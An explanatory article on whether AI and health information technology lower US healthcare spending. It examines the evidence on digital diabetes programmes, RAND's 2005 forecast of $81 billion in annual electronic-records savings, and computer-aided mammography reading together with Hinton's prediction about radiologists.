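# AI and healthcare costs: promised savings and measured savings

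## What counts as a saving and how it is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) in healthcare covers software that reads scans, drafts clinical notes, suggests diagnoses and handles bills and insurance paperwork. Consultancies, vendors and economists have forecast for years that this software will make care cheaper, often by hundreds of billions of dollars a year in the United States. In *AI Has the Potential to Lower Healthcare Spending. Will it?*, Pearson (2026), who runs an institute that assesses digital health products, reports that Americans spend more than $15,000 per person per year on healthcare, or 18% of GDP. Pearson adds that spending rose through decades of earlier technology and greater efficiency.

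A forecast can be right about what the software does but wrong about how much money it saves, because a gain for one party doesn't always benefit the others. The software may save a doctor time without saving money for the clinic that employs the doctor or the insurer that pays the clinic.

### Cost, price and spending

"Healthcare costs" can mean costs, prices or spending. Strictly, the cost of a visit is what the provider (a hospital, clinic or clinician) uses to deliver it, such as staff time, supplies and rent. The price is what the payer (an insurer, employer or government programme) pays for it. Spending is the price times the number of visits, added up over every kind of service.

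In a hypothetical clinic, a visit costs $90 to deliver and the insurer pays $120. At 10,000 visits a year, the insurer spends $1.2 million and the clinic keeps $300,000. If new software cuts the cost per visit to $80, the clinic keeps $400,000, but the insurer still spends $1.2 million. People who pay premiums will see no savings until the insurer negotiates a lower price or the number of visits falls.

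Much American care is fee-for-service: the payer pays for each visit, test or procedure, so providers earn more by doing more. Each bill carries codes for the diagnosis and the service, and a more complex visit has a higher code and a higher price. A clinic can therefore raise its income without seeing more patients, by recording more fully what was wrong and what the doctor did. Coding intensity is how severe or complex the codes are for a given group of patients. If a payer thinks a code is too high, it may pay the price of a lower one instead, which is called downcoding.

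In the United States, the price of a physician's service is usually based on relative value units (RVUs), which measure the work in that service. Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, gives each service a number of RVUs and multiplies it by a dollar rate. A service with twice the RVUs earns roughly twice the money, however long it takes on a given occasion.

Under capitation, the payer pays the provider a fixed sum per patient for a set period, however much care the patient gets. The provider keeps what it doesn't spend, so it gains from an avoided visit, whereas under fee-for-service it would lose income. Prior authorization controls the quantity of care by requiring the provider to get the payer's approval before giving a treatment. Spending falls when the payer refuses or when the doctor decides that asking isn't worth the trouble. Both sides employ staff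 to handle the requests.

### One hour of a physician's time

If an AI tool frees one hour for a physician paid $150 an hour, the vendor will probably claim a saving of $150. Whether anyone is $150 better off depends on what happens to that hour.

The physician may use the freed time to go home earlier. This is valuable, and the clinic may gain later if fewer doctors resign, but this month's salaries and the payer's bill stay the same. Or the clinic may book three more patients at $120 each. Its cost per visit falls and its revenue rises by $360, but the payer's bill also rises by $360 unless those patients would otherwise have gone elsewhere. Or the clinic may combine enough freed hours across its staff to leave a vacancy unfilled. Its costs then fall, but the payer still pays the same price per visit, or the same sum per patient under capitation, until the next negotiation.

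An hour saved lowers the payer's bill only if it leads to fewer or cheaper billed services, or if the payer insists on a lower price because visits have become cheaper to deliver. Pearson ranks insisting on a lower price among the hardest changes to make in the industry and calls it the most important.

Staffing costs also change in steps. AJMC's *Does Quality Improvement Save Money?*, a summary of an article on hospital costs, explains that a ward saves on nurses only when patient numbers fall far enough to cut nursing hours, or when the ward closes. Spending on physicians' salaries barely changes without layoffs. According to the summary, shorter stays and faster radiology mostly "create capacity to treat additional patients."

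The $150 on the slide is a potential saving, an estimate of what somebody could save if the tool spread widely and worked as assumed. A realised saving is a measured reduction in spending compared with what the payer or provider would have spent without the tool. The net saving is what remains after the cost of buying, installing and running it. Pearson gives the example of a tool that saves a health system $10 million in labour but sells for $12 million, and notes that vendors rarely mention training or the disruption of switching systems in their sales pitches.

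British public bodies also distinguish cash-releasing savings, such as an actual budget reduction, from efficiency gains that only have a monetary value, as in the College of Policing's *Appendix* on types of benefit. Saving an hour of a doctor's time is an efficiency gain until it reduces a budget. The College also counts income generation as cash-releasing, but whether that is a saving depends on whose budget is measured, since a clinic that bills more gains cash that the payer loses. Raising cash is also different from creating value. The Health Economics Unit's *Valuing value instead of chasing cash* (2025), from a team of analysts in the British National Health Service, points out that the service could raise large sums by selling its hospitals to property developers.

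### Ways of measuring a saving, from weakest to strongest

A realised saving is the difference between actual spending and the counterfactual, the spending that would have happened without the technology. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so studies have to estimate it, and they differ mainly in how they do so.

A vendor case study is the weakest evidence, mostly because the company picks the customer, the period and the outcome, and can leave a bad result unpublished. The analysis may be good or bad, but a two-page brochure seldom gives enough detail for the reader to tell.

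A before-and-after comparison sets the same patients' spending in the year before the programme against their spending in the year after. One problem is that other things change at the same time, which Sunil Kripalani calls co-intervention in a commentary in *Implementation Science Workshop* (2016). The other is regression to the mean, which can be very large in healthcare.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an insurer picks out its 1,000 most expensive patients, who cost $30,000 each last year, and enrols them in a vendor's programme. Some have lasting illnesses, but others are on the list because they broke a hip or had one bad winter. Without the programme, the group would cost $20,000 each this year. The programme has no effect, so they cost the same with it, but the vendor compares the two years and reports savings of $10,000 per patient, or $10 million in total.

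If a comparison group chosen in the same way but not enrolled also drops to $20,000 per patient, and the enrolled patients cost $19,500 each, the programme has saved $500 per patient. If the programme itself costs $1,000 per patient, the insurer has lost $500 on each one, even though its report shows a $10,000 gain.

The effect has appeared at a similar scale in practice. *Health Care Hotspotting* (Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial of a celebrated programme in Camden, New Jersey, that used daily hospital data to find very frequent patients and sent nurses and social workers to help them after discharge. The researchers assigned 800 patients by lottery to the programme or to usual care. Among programme patients, the probability of a hospital admission was 38 percentage points lower in the six months after enrolment than in the six months before, but it fell by about as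 much in the control group. Within 180 days, 62.3% of programme patients and 61.7% of the control group were back in hospital. The before-and-after result also depended on the baseline. When the baseline is the period 12 to 18 months before enrolment, the same method gives a 29-point rise.

Finkelstein (2020) warns in *Did a high-profile program really slash hospital spending?* that health programmes are especially prone to regression to the mean because organisations tend to start them in response to extreme signals, such as high spending or advanced disease. For example, Teladoc Health's brochure *Virtual care closes gaps-in-care for Medicare members with diabetes* (2023) advertises a 14.6% decline in medical costs among members who started with high blood sugar readings. Some of those readings, and perhaps some of those costs, would have fallen without the programme.

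A better method is to compare users with matched controls, who are non-users of similar age, illness and past spending, over the same period. However, people who sign up for a programme differ from those who don't in ways that insurance records don't capture. In *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?*, Jones, Molitor and Reif (2020) offered a wellness programme to 3,300 randomly chosen university employees and withheld it from 1,534 others. Before the programme began, the employees who later took part were spending $1,384 a year less on medical care than those who declined. Comparing participants with non-participants produced savings similar to those in earlier studies, but the randomised comparison showed no significant effect on medical spending and was precise enough to rule out savings that large.

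Randomised trials provide the strongest evidence because chance decides who gets the programme, so the control group shows what would have happened without it. However, the Camden trial was too small to detect modest reductions, and an average can hide a benefit for some patients. Yang, Wiest and colleagues, some of them employees of the organisation behind the programme, reanalysed the data in *Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial* (2023) and found fewer readmissions among patients who took part more. This result is interesting but deserves less weight than the main one, because the trial did not randomise how much each patient took part.

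### Digital diabetes programmes

For more than a decade, companies have sold digital diabetes programmes, some marketed as AI, to employers and insurers, usually promising lower medical bills. Livongo, now part of Teladoc Health, is the best known. Its members get a connected glucose meter and free test strips. An algorithm sends a tailored message after each reading, and a human diabetes educator contacts them when a reading is dangerous.

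Livongo's savings figures look similar, but they rest on different kinds of evidence. In a press release, the company estimated savings of $73 to $99 per member per month. It inferred this from a fall in members' HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over about three months, because other research links lower HbA1c to lower spending. A Livongo case study used insurance claims from two employers to compare members with non-members who had diabetes, and found a saving of $83.06 a month.

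The most careful of the company-linked analyses is *Reduced medical spending associated with increased use of a remote diabetes management program* (2019). It compared how spending changed for 2,261 members and 8,741 non-members at three employers. Members' medical spending fell by 21.9% relative to non-members', which the researchers estimated was worth $88 a month. After paying the average price of $68, employers would save about $20. The drug company Eli Lilly funded the work as part of a collaboration with Livongo. Four of the researchers worked for Livongo and four for Eli Lilly, and another had received consulting payments from Livongo.

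The ties alone don't make the number wrong. There are more specific reasons for doubt:

- Members had cost *more* than non-members in the year before, $612 a month against $554. The researchers themselves speculate that a recent costly episode had prompted people to enrol, which is very nearly a recipe for regression to the mean. (A second analysis, with matched non-members and the staggered launch dates, gave about $90, so selection may not explain everything.)
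- The analysis left out pharmacy spending. If the programme got people to take their medicines more regularly, part of the bill would have gone up out of sight.
- The 21.9% comes from a regression on the logarithm of spending, which describes proportional changes and gives a few huge bills much less weight than they have in the budget. The researchers then applied it to average dollars. Visits to emergency departments and hospital stays did not change significantly. Most of the fall was in office-based care.

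The Peterson Health Technology Institute, which Pearson runs, reviewed published and company-supplied evidence on eight products in *Digital Diabetes Management Solutions* (2024). Patients under usual care generally improved too, so the review counted only the improvement beyond theirs. Of ten studies with a comparison group, only three found a difference of at least half a percentage point in HbA1c, the institute's threshold for a clinically meaningful benefit. The best evidence for Livongo was a randomised trial that found a difference of 0.37 points after a year, which was not statistically significant.

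The institute then turned blood sugar into money. It took average annual spending of $17,335 for a commercially insured person with type 2 diabetes, and assumed from earlier research that each full point of HbA1c lowers total spending by 1.7%. For 0.37 points that gives

$$\$17{,}335 \times 0.017 \times 0.37 \approx \$109 \text{ a year},$$

or about $9 a month, a tenth of the figure in the company-linked study. The average price of such programmes was $768 a year. The institute puts the net result at a *rise* of $484 per user. (Plain subtraction gives $659. The gap is close to the $178 a year that the institute estimates for test strips and lancets, which many programmes include, although its text also says that it did not count supplies as a saving. Spending goes up either way.)

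Payment methods also affect spending. Some products reach patients through doctors, who bill the insurer fee-for-service for reviewing the readings. The institute estimated those bills at up to $2,102 a year for a commercially insured patient, against savings of about $100. This arrangement adds roughly four times as much to spending, although the technology is much the same.

One product, Virta, did better. It uses a strict low-carbohydrate diet under close supervision, and after a year its members' HbA1c had fallen by 1.3 points more than under usual care. Virta estimated first-year savings of $3,094 against a list price of $2,868, which would leave the payer $226 ahead. The institute could not verify the savings, and the study behind the HbA1c result was not randomised, so it probably attracted people who were willing to follow a strict diet.

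Several companies called the institute's analysis "flawed," according to Fierce Healthcare's *Diabetes management tools not worth the cost, study finds*. It does have a real weakness, because the institute inferred savings from HbA1c instead of measuring spending. Livongo's press release had used the same method, but without a proper comparison and with a higher value per point. If a programme saves money by replacing office visits, as the company-linked study suggests, a calculation based on blood sugar will miss those savings.

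That error would have to be large to change the conclusion, though. The institute also tried a far more generous assumption, taken from a simulation in which blood pressure and cholesterol improved as well. The programmes then roughly broke even in the first year for commercial insurers but still added to spending over three years, because the benefit fades while the monthly fee stays the same. Settling the question would take a large randomised trial that measured spending, including pharmacy bills. The Livongo trial in the assessment had 119 participants, which is enough to provide some evidence about blood sugar but far too few to provide much about spending.

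## Electronic health records: the 2005 forecast of $81 billion a year

An electronic health record (EHR) is a digital version of the patient's chart, and in American hospitals it also supplies the information for the bill. The best-known forecast of EHR savings predates the current wave of AI. Its fifteen-year horizon ended in 2018, so it can now be compared with actual results.

### Hospital computing before 2005

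In the 1960s and 1970s, IBM and Lockheed made films promoting hospital computers as a way to reduce paperwork and improve care. One of the most ambitious systems of the time was Technicon's Medical Information System at El Camino Hospital, a 464-bed community hospital in Mountain View, California. Staff used it to enter doctors' orders and look up test results, medication schedules and diets. In 1974 the hospital calculated that the system cost $67,000 a month and saved $86,000. Less than half of the saving came from paper forms and clerical labour, and the rest came from "cost containment," which is harder to identify in a budget.

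The federal government paid for two evaluations, which disagreed about whether the system saved money. Gall, Cook and colleagues (1975) carried out the hospital's own evaluation, judged the system cost-effective and attributed 95% of the savings to labour. They estimated savings of $360,000 to $600,000 a year, according to *Computerized Hospital Medical Information Systems Need Further Evaluation To Ensure Benefits* (1980), a report by Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office. But the hospital's evaluation covered only the tasks most likely to benefit, such as nursing. Battelle, an outside contractor, examined the hospital's total costs in a study finished in 1979. Nursing costs per patient had fallen by 5%, but total expenses had risen by $677,000, because the system cost $947,000 to run and saved less than a third of that.

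The auditors found that the responsible federal research centre had provided about $29.5 million over nine years for projects on hospital information systems. It spent only 2.5% of that on evaluating the systems in hospitals, all of it at El Camino.

A randomised trial had more encouraging results. In *Physician Inpatient Order Writing on Microcomputer Workstations*, Tierney, Miller and colleagues (1993) studied 68 teams of doctors and medical students at an urban public hospital. Some teams wrote all their orders on workstations linked to the patients' records, and the others used paper charts. Across 5,219 patients, charges averaged $6,077 per admission with the workstations and $6,964 without them, a difference of $887, or 12.7%. Charges for beds, tests and drugs were all significantly lower with the workstations, and the hospital's costs were lower by a similar proportion. Stays were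 0.89 days shorter, though that could be chance (p = 0.11). Interns using the workstations spent 33 minutes longer writing orders over a ten-hour observation period.

This trial is good evidence that a computer system can reduce the cost of a hospital stay. Tierney and colleagues estimated savings of more than $3 million a year for the hospital's medicine service and "potentially tens of billions of dollars nationwide." The first estimate is close to what they measured, but the second depends on thousands of other hospitals doing as well with different software and staff, which the trial could not test.

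### How RAND reached $81 billion

In August 2003, RAND (2003), a non-profit research organisation, announced a study of how much money health information technology could save the United States and how much it could improve care. Its sponsors were Cerner, General Electric, Hewlett-Packard, Johnson & Johnson and Xerox. Cerner and General Electric sold electronic records systems.

Hillestad, Bigelow and colleagues forecast savings of $81 billion a year in *Can Electronic Medical Record Systems Transform Health Care?* (2005). They estimated that 20–25% of hospitals and 15–20% of physicians' offices had electronic systems at the time. They collected reports, mostly from peer-reviewed journals, of savings from such systems at particular hospitals and clinics, then scaled those effects up to the whole country using the characteristics of the providers that had reported them. Finally, they simulated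 fifteen years of adoption starting in 2004, drawing many times from the range of possible effects, and reported the average.

Efficiency savings were forecast to reach $77.4 billion a year by the fifteenth year, with 90% of providers using the systems. Fewer harmful drug errors would add about $1 billion in hospitals and $3.5 billion outside them, bringing the total to the "more than $81 billion" in the paper's abstract.

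Shorter hospital stays made up $34.7 billion of the total, almost half, and savings in nurses' time another $13.7 billion. Savings in physicians' offices from no longer typing up dictated notes and fetching paper charts, probably the most obvious costs of a paper system, came to only $3.2 billion. The forecast therefore depended mostly on hospitals changing how they treat patients and use their staff, and much less on getting rid of paper.

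The $81 billion is also a gross figure for the final year. The path to it looks more modest:

| RAND's estimate | Billions of dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Efficiency savings in year 5 | 21.3 |
| Efficiency savings in year 10 | 59.2 |
| Efficiency savings in year 15 | 77.4 |
| Average efficiency savings over 15 years | 41.8 |
| Average cost of the systems over 15 years | about 8 |
| Average net saving over 15 years | about 34 |

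The paper added that better prevention and management of chronic disease could eventually double the savings. The modeled savings were $147 billion a year if every eligible patient took part. The researchers knew this was unrealistic, since patients follow lifestyle advice only about 10% of the time, and cut the figure to around $40 billion. In his Senate testimony, *The Potential Benefits and Costs of Increased Adoption of Health Information Technology*, Hillestad (2008) said that the team had not estimated cost savings from healthier patients, because preventing one disease can raise costs if people live longer and develop others. This is a sound reason to exclude those savings, but the 2005 paper had included them.

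### The weak points in the calculation

The most thorough criticism came from the Congressional Budget Office, the non-partisan agency that estimates what proposed laws will cost. Its *Evidence on the Costs and Benefits of Health Information Technology* (2008) concluded that RAND had significantly overstated the savings.

The most damaging objection concerns the choice of studies. Some published studies had found that computer systems saved nothing or made things worse. Hillestad and colleagues attributed these results to "ineffective or not-yet-effective implementation" and based their estimate on the favourable studies. Suppose that ten hospitals install a system. Four cut their costs by 10%, four see no change and two see costs rise by 5%. The average saving is 3%. A forecaster who uses only the four successes will predict 10%, more than three times the actual average, even though the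 figures for those four hospitals are accurate.

(RAND's model did assume that newly adopting providers would achieve at least part of the reported benefit, which softens the problem somewhat. It doesn't allow for providers that get no benefit at all.)

The evidence for shorter stays, the largest item, was thin. Two of the three studies were case studies of single hospitals, which found reductions of 5% and 30%. The third used data from 1996, when hospitals were already cutting costs sharply under pressure from managed care. RAND also assumed that a stay 10% shorter costs 10% less. But if a computer gets a patient the same scan on Tuesday instead of Thursday, the hospital still pays for the scan and saves only two days of room and board. Some hospitals also shorten stays by sending patients to nursing facilities sooner, which moves part of the cost to another bill.

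Small practices presented a similar difficulty. About half of American physicians worked in practices with fewer than four practitioners, where the person who fetched the charts usually also booked appointments and sent bills. Removing the charts reduces that person's work, but the practice still has to pay their salary.

The Congressional Budget Office also objected that RAND compared 90% adoption with a baseline in which adoption stayed at its 2004 level for fifteen years. Hospitals were going to buy more record systems anyway, so a new law would produce savings only through the purchases it caused or brought forward.

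RAND replied that its estimate was conservative because it left out savings on billing, malpractice and long-term care, and because it reported averages rather than the upper end of its range. These omissions could offset some of the overstatement, but they don't correct the estimates that RAND did include, and the savings on billing in particular were a guess.

The Congressional Budget Office's *The RAND health IT study redux* (2008) said it was not criticising the study for its funding. That seems right, because the questionable assumptions are all visible in the paper. Hillestad and colleagues themselves wrote that the evidence was "not robust enough to make strong predictions."

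### From forecast to subsidy

RAND presented the forecast of $81 billion a year as a reason for the government to act. The briefing slides in Hillestad (2005), *Can Information Technology Transform Health Care?*, include the lines "Very limited published evidence" and "Government should act now."

The economic argument for a subsidy was reasonable, because doctors and hospitals had to buy the systems while most of the savings would go to payers. RAND estimated that Medicare would save about $23 billion a year and private payers $31 billion. Fee-for-service payment gave hospitals little reason to buy software that would help them avoid duplicate tests or admissions. Hillestad told the Senate that this was a market failure. One option he suggested was to pay physicians $1.50 per patient encounter for three years, at a cost of about $2 billion. He estimated that this would be worth about $16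 billion over fifteen years.

A few weeks after Barack Obama's inauguration in 2009, Congress passed the Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act as part of that year's economic stimulus. The act paid hospitals and doctors for "meaningful use" of electronic records. Nextgov's *Where are the electronic health record savings?* puts the sum at $27 billion.

It is hard to say how much RAND contributed to this, since supporters also expected safer care and a boost to the economy. Abelson and Creswell (2013) wrote in the New York Times article *In Second Look, Few Savings From Digital Health Records* that RAND's predictions had helped drive the industry's growth and encouraged the government to pay. They also noted that Cerner's revenue had nearly tripled, from $1 billion in 2005 to a projected $3 billion in 2013.

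Later accounts dropped the forecast's conditions, and some also misstated the amount or the period. Nextgov's *Feud erupts over forecasts of health IT's long-term costs* (2008) gave the savings as $80 million a year, and *The Failed Promise of Electronic Health Records* gave them as $80 billion over a decade.

### RAND's reassessment

In January 2013, two RAND researchers who had not worked on the original study revisited it in *What It Will Take to Achieve the As-Yet-Unfulfilled Promises* (Kellermann and Jones, 2013). They found that the quality and efficiency of care were at best marginally better than in 2005. About 40% of physicians and 27% of hospitals had at least a basic EHR. Many clinicians found the software hard to use, and systems from different companies could not exchange records. Kellermann and Jones compared these systems to frequent-flyer cards, which tie the customer to one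 company, and said patients needed something like a bank card that works in any machine. They also wrote that providers had seldom reorganised their work around the new systems, and that most still earned more by providing more care.

RAND's *More Changes in Health Care Needed to Fulfill Promise* (2013), the press release for the article, reports that annual health spending had grown by $800 billion since the forecast. Many news reports repeated this figure, but it is weak evidence about whether EHRs saved money. Abelson and Creswell explained that spending rose for many reasons, including an ageing population and new treatments, and that RAND had not tried to estimate the records' effect in dollars. An $800 billion rise is consistent with EHRs having saved nothing, and also with their having saved the full $81 billion if spending would otherwise have risen by $881 billion.

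The timing of the reassessment was also a little unfair, because the forecast had savings growing from $21 billion in its fifth year to $59 billion in its tenth. Informatics Professor (2013), a blog on medical computing, called the reassessment a mid-study result and said it was too early to conclude that the benefits would never come. Productivity gains from new technology often arrive late, for reasons a later section covers. Better evidence has to come from comparing providers that have EHRs with providers that don't.

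### Costs and billing after adoption

Such comparisons give mixed results, with little sign of savings on the scale that RAND described. The most favourable, *Measuring the Cost Impact of Hospital Information Systems* (Borzekowski, 2002), predates the forecast. It followed about 3,000 American hospitals from 1987 to 1994 and found that costs at the most thoroughly automated ones declined three and five years after they adopted new systems. The delay fits the idea that the benefits take time. However, hospitals that automate thoroughly may also have better managers, who would have cut costs anyway.

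A later study by David Himmelstein and colleagues compared hospitals' computerisation with their costs and found no savings, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *A Comprehensive Study Finds No Savings from Electronic Medical Records Efforts*. The economist Mark Pauly was not surprised. He advised patience, saying that any savings might be many years away.

EHRs may increase the amount of care patients receive. RAND had expected them to reduce testing, because a doctor who can see an earlier scan doesn't need to order another. But *Digital Records May Not Cut Health Costs, Study Cautions* (Lohr, 2012) describes a study that concluded that computerised records may encourage doctors to order expensive tests more often. One possible explanation is that doctors order more tests when ordering is easy and the results appear on their screens. Another is that doctors who already favour testing are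 quicker to adopt computerised records.

An EHR can also increase bills by prompting a doctor to record every symptom and every part of an examination, which makes higher-paying billing codes easier to justify. Conversable Economist's *Why Has Health Information Technology Been Ineffective?* (2013) quotes a New York Times analysis of Medicare data that found hospitals received $1 billion more in 2010 than five years earlier, at least partly because they had changed the billing codes for emergency-room patients. Regulators told the newspaper that physicians had raised their payments for office visits by billions of dollars in a similar way.

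The $1 billion figure comes from a before-and-after comparison that doesn't separate hospitals with EHRs from those without them, and some emergency patients may really have been sicker in 2010. Still, hospitals have a clear incentive to use EHRs to bill for more, because their payment depends on the codes they submit. Kellermann and Jones observed that many vendors designed their products mainly to support documentation and billing, as one would expect given that incentive. AI software for medical coding now does this work more directly.

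The National Academy of Medicine's *Information Technology Interoperability and Use for Better Care and Evidence* found many detailed studies showing that health information technology was valuable in particular uses, but none showing a favourable effect across the industry as a whole. This evidence is missing partly because of flaws in the research. RAND's *Researchers Propose Changes to Improve Research About Health Information Technology* (2015) argued that too many studies used incomplete measures of value and gave too little information about how providers had adopted the systems.

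### Whether anyone has tried what RAND described

RAND's reply is that the forecast has not failed, because the conditions it assumed have not been met. The 2005 paper defined a potential saving as one "assuming that interconnected and interoperable EMR systems are adopted widely and used effectively." (EMR, for electronic medical record, means much the same as EHR here.) The paper also assumed appropriate changes in healthcare. Kellermann and Jones reviewed these conditions, found that the country had met none of them, and concluded that the original analysis was sound.

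The reply is correct about what the paper said, and critics who treat the $81 billion as an unconditional prediction misread it. But some of the conditions explain the missing savings better than others.

Poor connections between systems explain rather little of the shortfall in savings. The Congressional Budget Office pointed out that RAND's savings came mainly from lower costs inside hospitals and physicians' practices. A separate study, by the Center for Information Technology Leadership, estimated the savings from full exchange of records between providers and left out internal efficiency. A hospital's nurses can spend less time on paperwork even if the hospital doesn't exchange records with others. Exchange may well have some value too. RAND's *Health Information Exchanges Show Promise, but More Work Is Needed* (2014) found some evidence of lower emergency department costs, but researchers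 had evaluated only a few of the more than 100 organisations that existed to share records.

Slow adoption explains why national savings were small, but even hospitals that adopted EHRs showed no clear savings over those that didn't.

"Used effectively" is a harder condition to test. In 2005, RAND attributed studies' lack of savings to poor implementation and set those studies aside. In 2013, Kellermann and Jones explained the country's lack of savings in much the same way. Both explanations may be right, since bad software and bad training are common. But if the only sign of effective use is savings, no result could count against the forecast. A fair test would need a definition of effective use that researchers could check before looking at costs.

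The most convincing explanation is the way providers are paid. The Congressional Budget Office found the most promising examples in organisations that both pay for care and provide it. Kaiser Permanente, which combines a health plan with its own hospitals and doctors, used telephone and email consultations to reduce unnecessary office visits in regions with an EHR, compared with regions without one. Like a provider under capitation, Kaiser benefits financially when a patient doesn't need to come in. By its own account, the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs its own hospitals, also lowered costs with its system.

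These cases suggest that EHRs can save money where the provider gains financially from providing less care. They don't show that the savings would reach $81 billion nationally, or how much of the savings comes from the software rather than from the way the organisation is paid. HITECH was a poor test of this because it subsidised the software while most American healthcare remained fee-for-service.

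## Reading medical images: from computer-aided detection to deep learning

Radiologists are doctors who interpret medical images such as X-rays and computed tomography (CT) scans. They are well paid and most of the images they read are already digital, so their work was an obvious place to look for savings from AI. American clinics have used software to help read mammograms (X-rays of the breast) since the late 1990s, long enough to measure its effects.

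### Computer-aided detection and its fee

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks areas of a mammogram with patterns that can indicate cancer, and a radiologist decides whether each mark matters. Programmers wrote the rules for early CAD programs by hand. To find calcifications, for example, a programmer had to define their shape and brightness in advance, as *Expanding Horizons* explains. With deep learning, the programmer supplies many example images instead, and the algorithm derives the useful features from them.

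The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, approved computer-aided detection (CAD) in 1998 after promising results on test sets of mammograms. In 2001 radiologists still used it for fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms. Then Congress required Medicare to cover it, Medicare raised its payment in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists were using it for 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population.

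The fee explains much of this. From March 2003 Medicare paid $19.13 per mammogram for CAD, according to AuntMinnie's *U.S. increases CAD reimbursement* (2003). Of that, $3.31 was for the doctor's work and $15.82 was the "technical component," which mainly covers equipment. A clinic that screened 10,000 Medicare patients a year could collect $158,200 in technical fees, whether or not the software found any more cancers.

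By 2015 Medicare's fee had fallen to about $7, but many private insurers paid more than $20, and the country was spending over $400 million a year on CAD. That is about $1 in every $10,000 spent on healthcare, according to Imaging Technology News (2015).

### Two studies of CAD in ordinary clinics

Fenton and colleagues (2007) examined 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women at 43 facilities in three states, taken between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the facilities introduced CAD during that period. They compared those seven before and after the change, and also compared them with the 36 that never used CAD, adjusting for differences such as the women's ages and the radiologists' experience.

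After CAD arrived, radiologists recalled more women for further tests, and biopsies rose by about 20%. The number of cancers found hardly changed. Fenton and colleagues estimated that CAD led to 157 extra recalls and 15 extra biopsies for each additional cancer found. Nationwide use, they calculated, could raise the annual cost of screening by 18%, or $550 million, counting both the fees and the follow-up tests. (One of the researchers owned shares in the company that made the software, so the result went against his financial interest.)

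Only 156 of the women screened with CAD in the study had cancer, too few to rule out a real improvement in detection. The software was also new to the radiologists, so defenders of CAD could reasonably say that the radiologists needed practice.

Lehman and colleagues (2015) dealt with both problems. They compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with CAD to 129,807 read without it. The mammograms came from 323,973 women, and 271 radiologists read them between 2003 and 2009. Excluding each radiologist's first year with the software did not change the results.

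| Measure | Fenton, before CAD | Fenton, after CAD | Lehman, without CAD | Lehman, with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers caught (sensitivity) | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Share of healthy women cleared (specificity) | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Women recalled for more tests | 10.1% | 13.2% | 9.1% | 8.7% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.10 | 4.06 |

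CAD improved none of these measures in the second study. Among the 107 radiologists who sometimes used it and sometimes didn't, sensitivity was lower with it (83.3%) than without it (89.6%). This may be because radiologists grow less suspicious of areas the software leaves unmarked, an effect an earlier experiment had found. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this comparison because it covers only a subgroup, and the mammograms were not randomly assigned to CAD.

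The increase in recalls seems to have shrunk over the years. A follow-up of 1.6 million mammograms at 90 centres, summarised by NEJM Clinician, found that the recall rate rose only from 8.4% to 8.9% where clinics adopted CAD, and Lehman and colleagues found no rise. Perhaps radiologists learned to ignore most of the marks because, according to Fenton and colleagues, they saw nearly 2,000 false marks for every mark on a cancer. Radiologists who ignore the marks get little benefit from the software, but insurers still pay the fee for its use.

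Payers found it hard to stop paying for CAD. An Oregon insurer, ODS, stopped because of the 2007 study and then reversed its decision, according to AuntMinnie's *Oregon CAD flare-up subsides, but questions remain*. Medicare stopped paying for CAD in 2018, twenty years after it was approved, according to UCLA Health. UCLA Health also reports a warning from two researchers, Joann Elmore and Christoph Lee, who want Medicare to tie payment for newer imaging AI to better patient outcomes rather than better scores in artificial tests.

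### Hinton's forecast

CAD added a fee to each reading but did not replace the radiologist. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, because it was "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years, or ten at most. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that two other leading AI researchers were on stage and neither objected.

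Hinton put no dollar figure on this, but it implies a large saving in labour. American radiologists earned an average of $571,000 in 2025, so a hospital that replaced ten of them would save $5.7 million a year before software costs. The consultancy Accenture, whose wider forecast is covered below, expected AI image diagnosis to save $3 billion a year by 2026, equal to the pay of about 5,250 radiologists.

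The forecast's ten years have passed, and the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% since it was made, according to *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In May 2026, 1,470 of the 7,469 job postings for radiologists had been open for more than 60 days. Average pay had risen 9% in a year. Caseloads grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (Lohr, 2025) found that the radiology staff at the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital system that uses a great deal of AI, grew by 55% to more than 400. The American College of Radiology expects the supply of radiologists to grow by another 26% over 30 years, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*.

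Given these numbers, the forecast that radiologists would become unnecessary was wrong. The numbers are much weaker evidence on whether AI saved labour, because nobody knows how many radiologists the country would have needed without it. If caseloads had grown just as fast and every reading had taken as long as it did in 2016, the shortage might be worse.

The shortage of radiologists would be worse if students had taken Hinton's advice. Radiology residency takes five or six years, so a gap in recruitment in 2016 would have meant fewer new radiologists from around 2022, when demand was rising.

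The forecast was far off partly because reading images is only part of a radiologist's job. Radiologists also advise other doctors, talk to patients and, in some specialties, carry out procedures. Christoph Herpfer, an economist quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, argues that when software takes over one task, doctors spend more time on the others. In The Penn Gazette's *Premature Autopsy*, the radiologist John Mongan says the forecasters "understood computer vision but didn't really understand radiology."

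Payment rules affect costs at least as much. Medicare and Medicaid (the public programme for people on low incomes) pay for reading a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, so a hospital would still need a physician for that even if its software could read every scan perfectly.

Demand for scans also grew, and Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes part of the rise to AI tools that make imaging cheaper and faster. AI could also increase scanning by helping other doctors read scans without a radiologist. Imaging Technology News' *Study Reveals Higher Imaging Use When Ordering Clinicians Interpret Their Own Imaging* (2026) describes an analysis of 24.2 million Medicare office visits. The odds that a scan followed a visit were 188% higher when clinicians interpreted the scans they ordered. Some of those clinicians may have had patients who needed more scans, but they could also earn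 a second fee for interpreting the scans.

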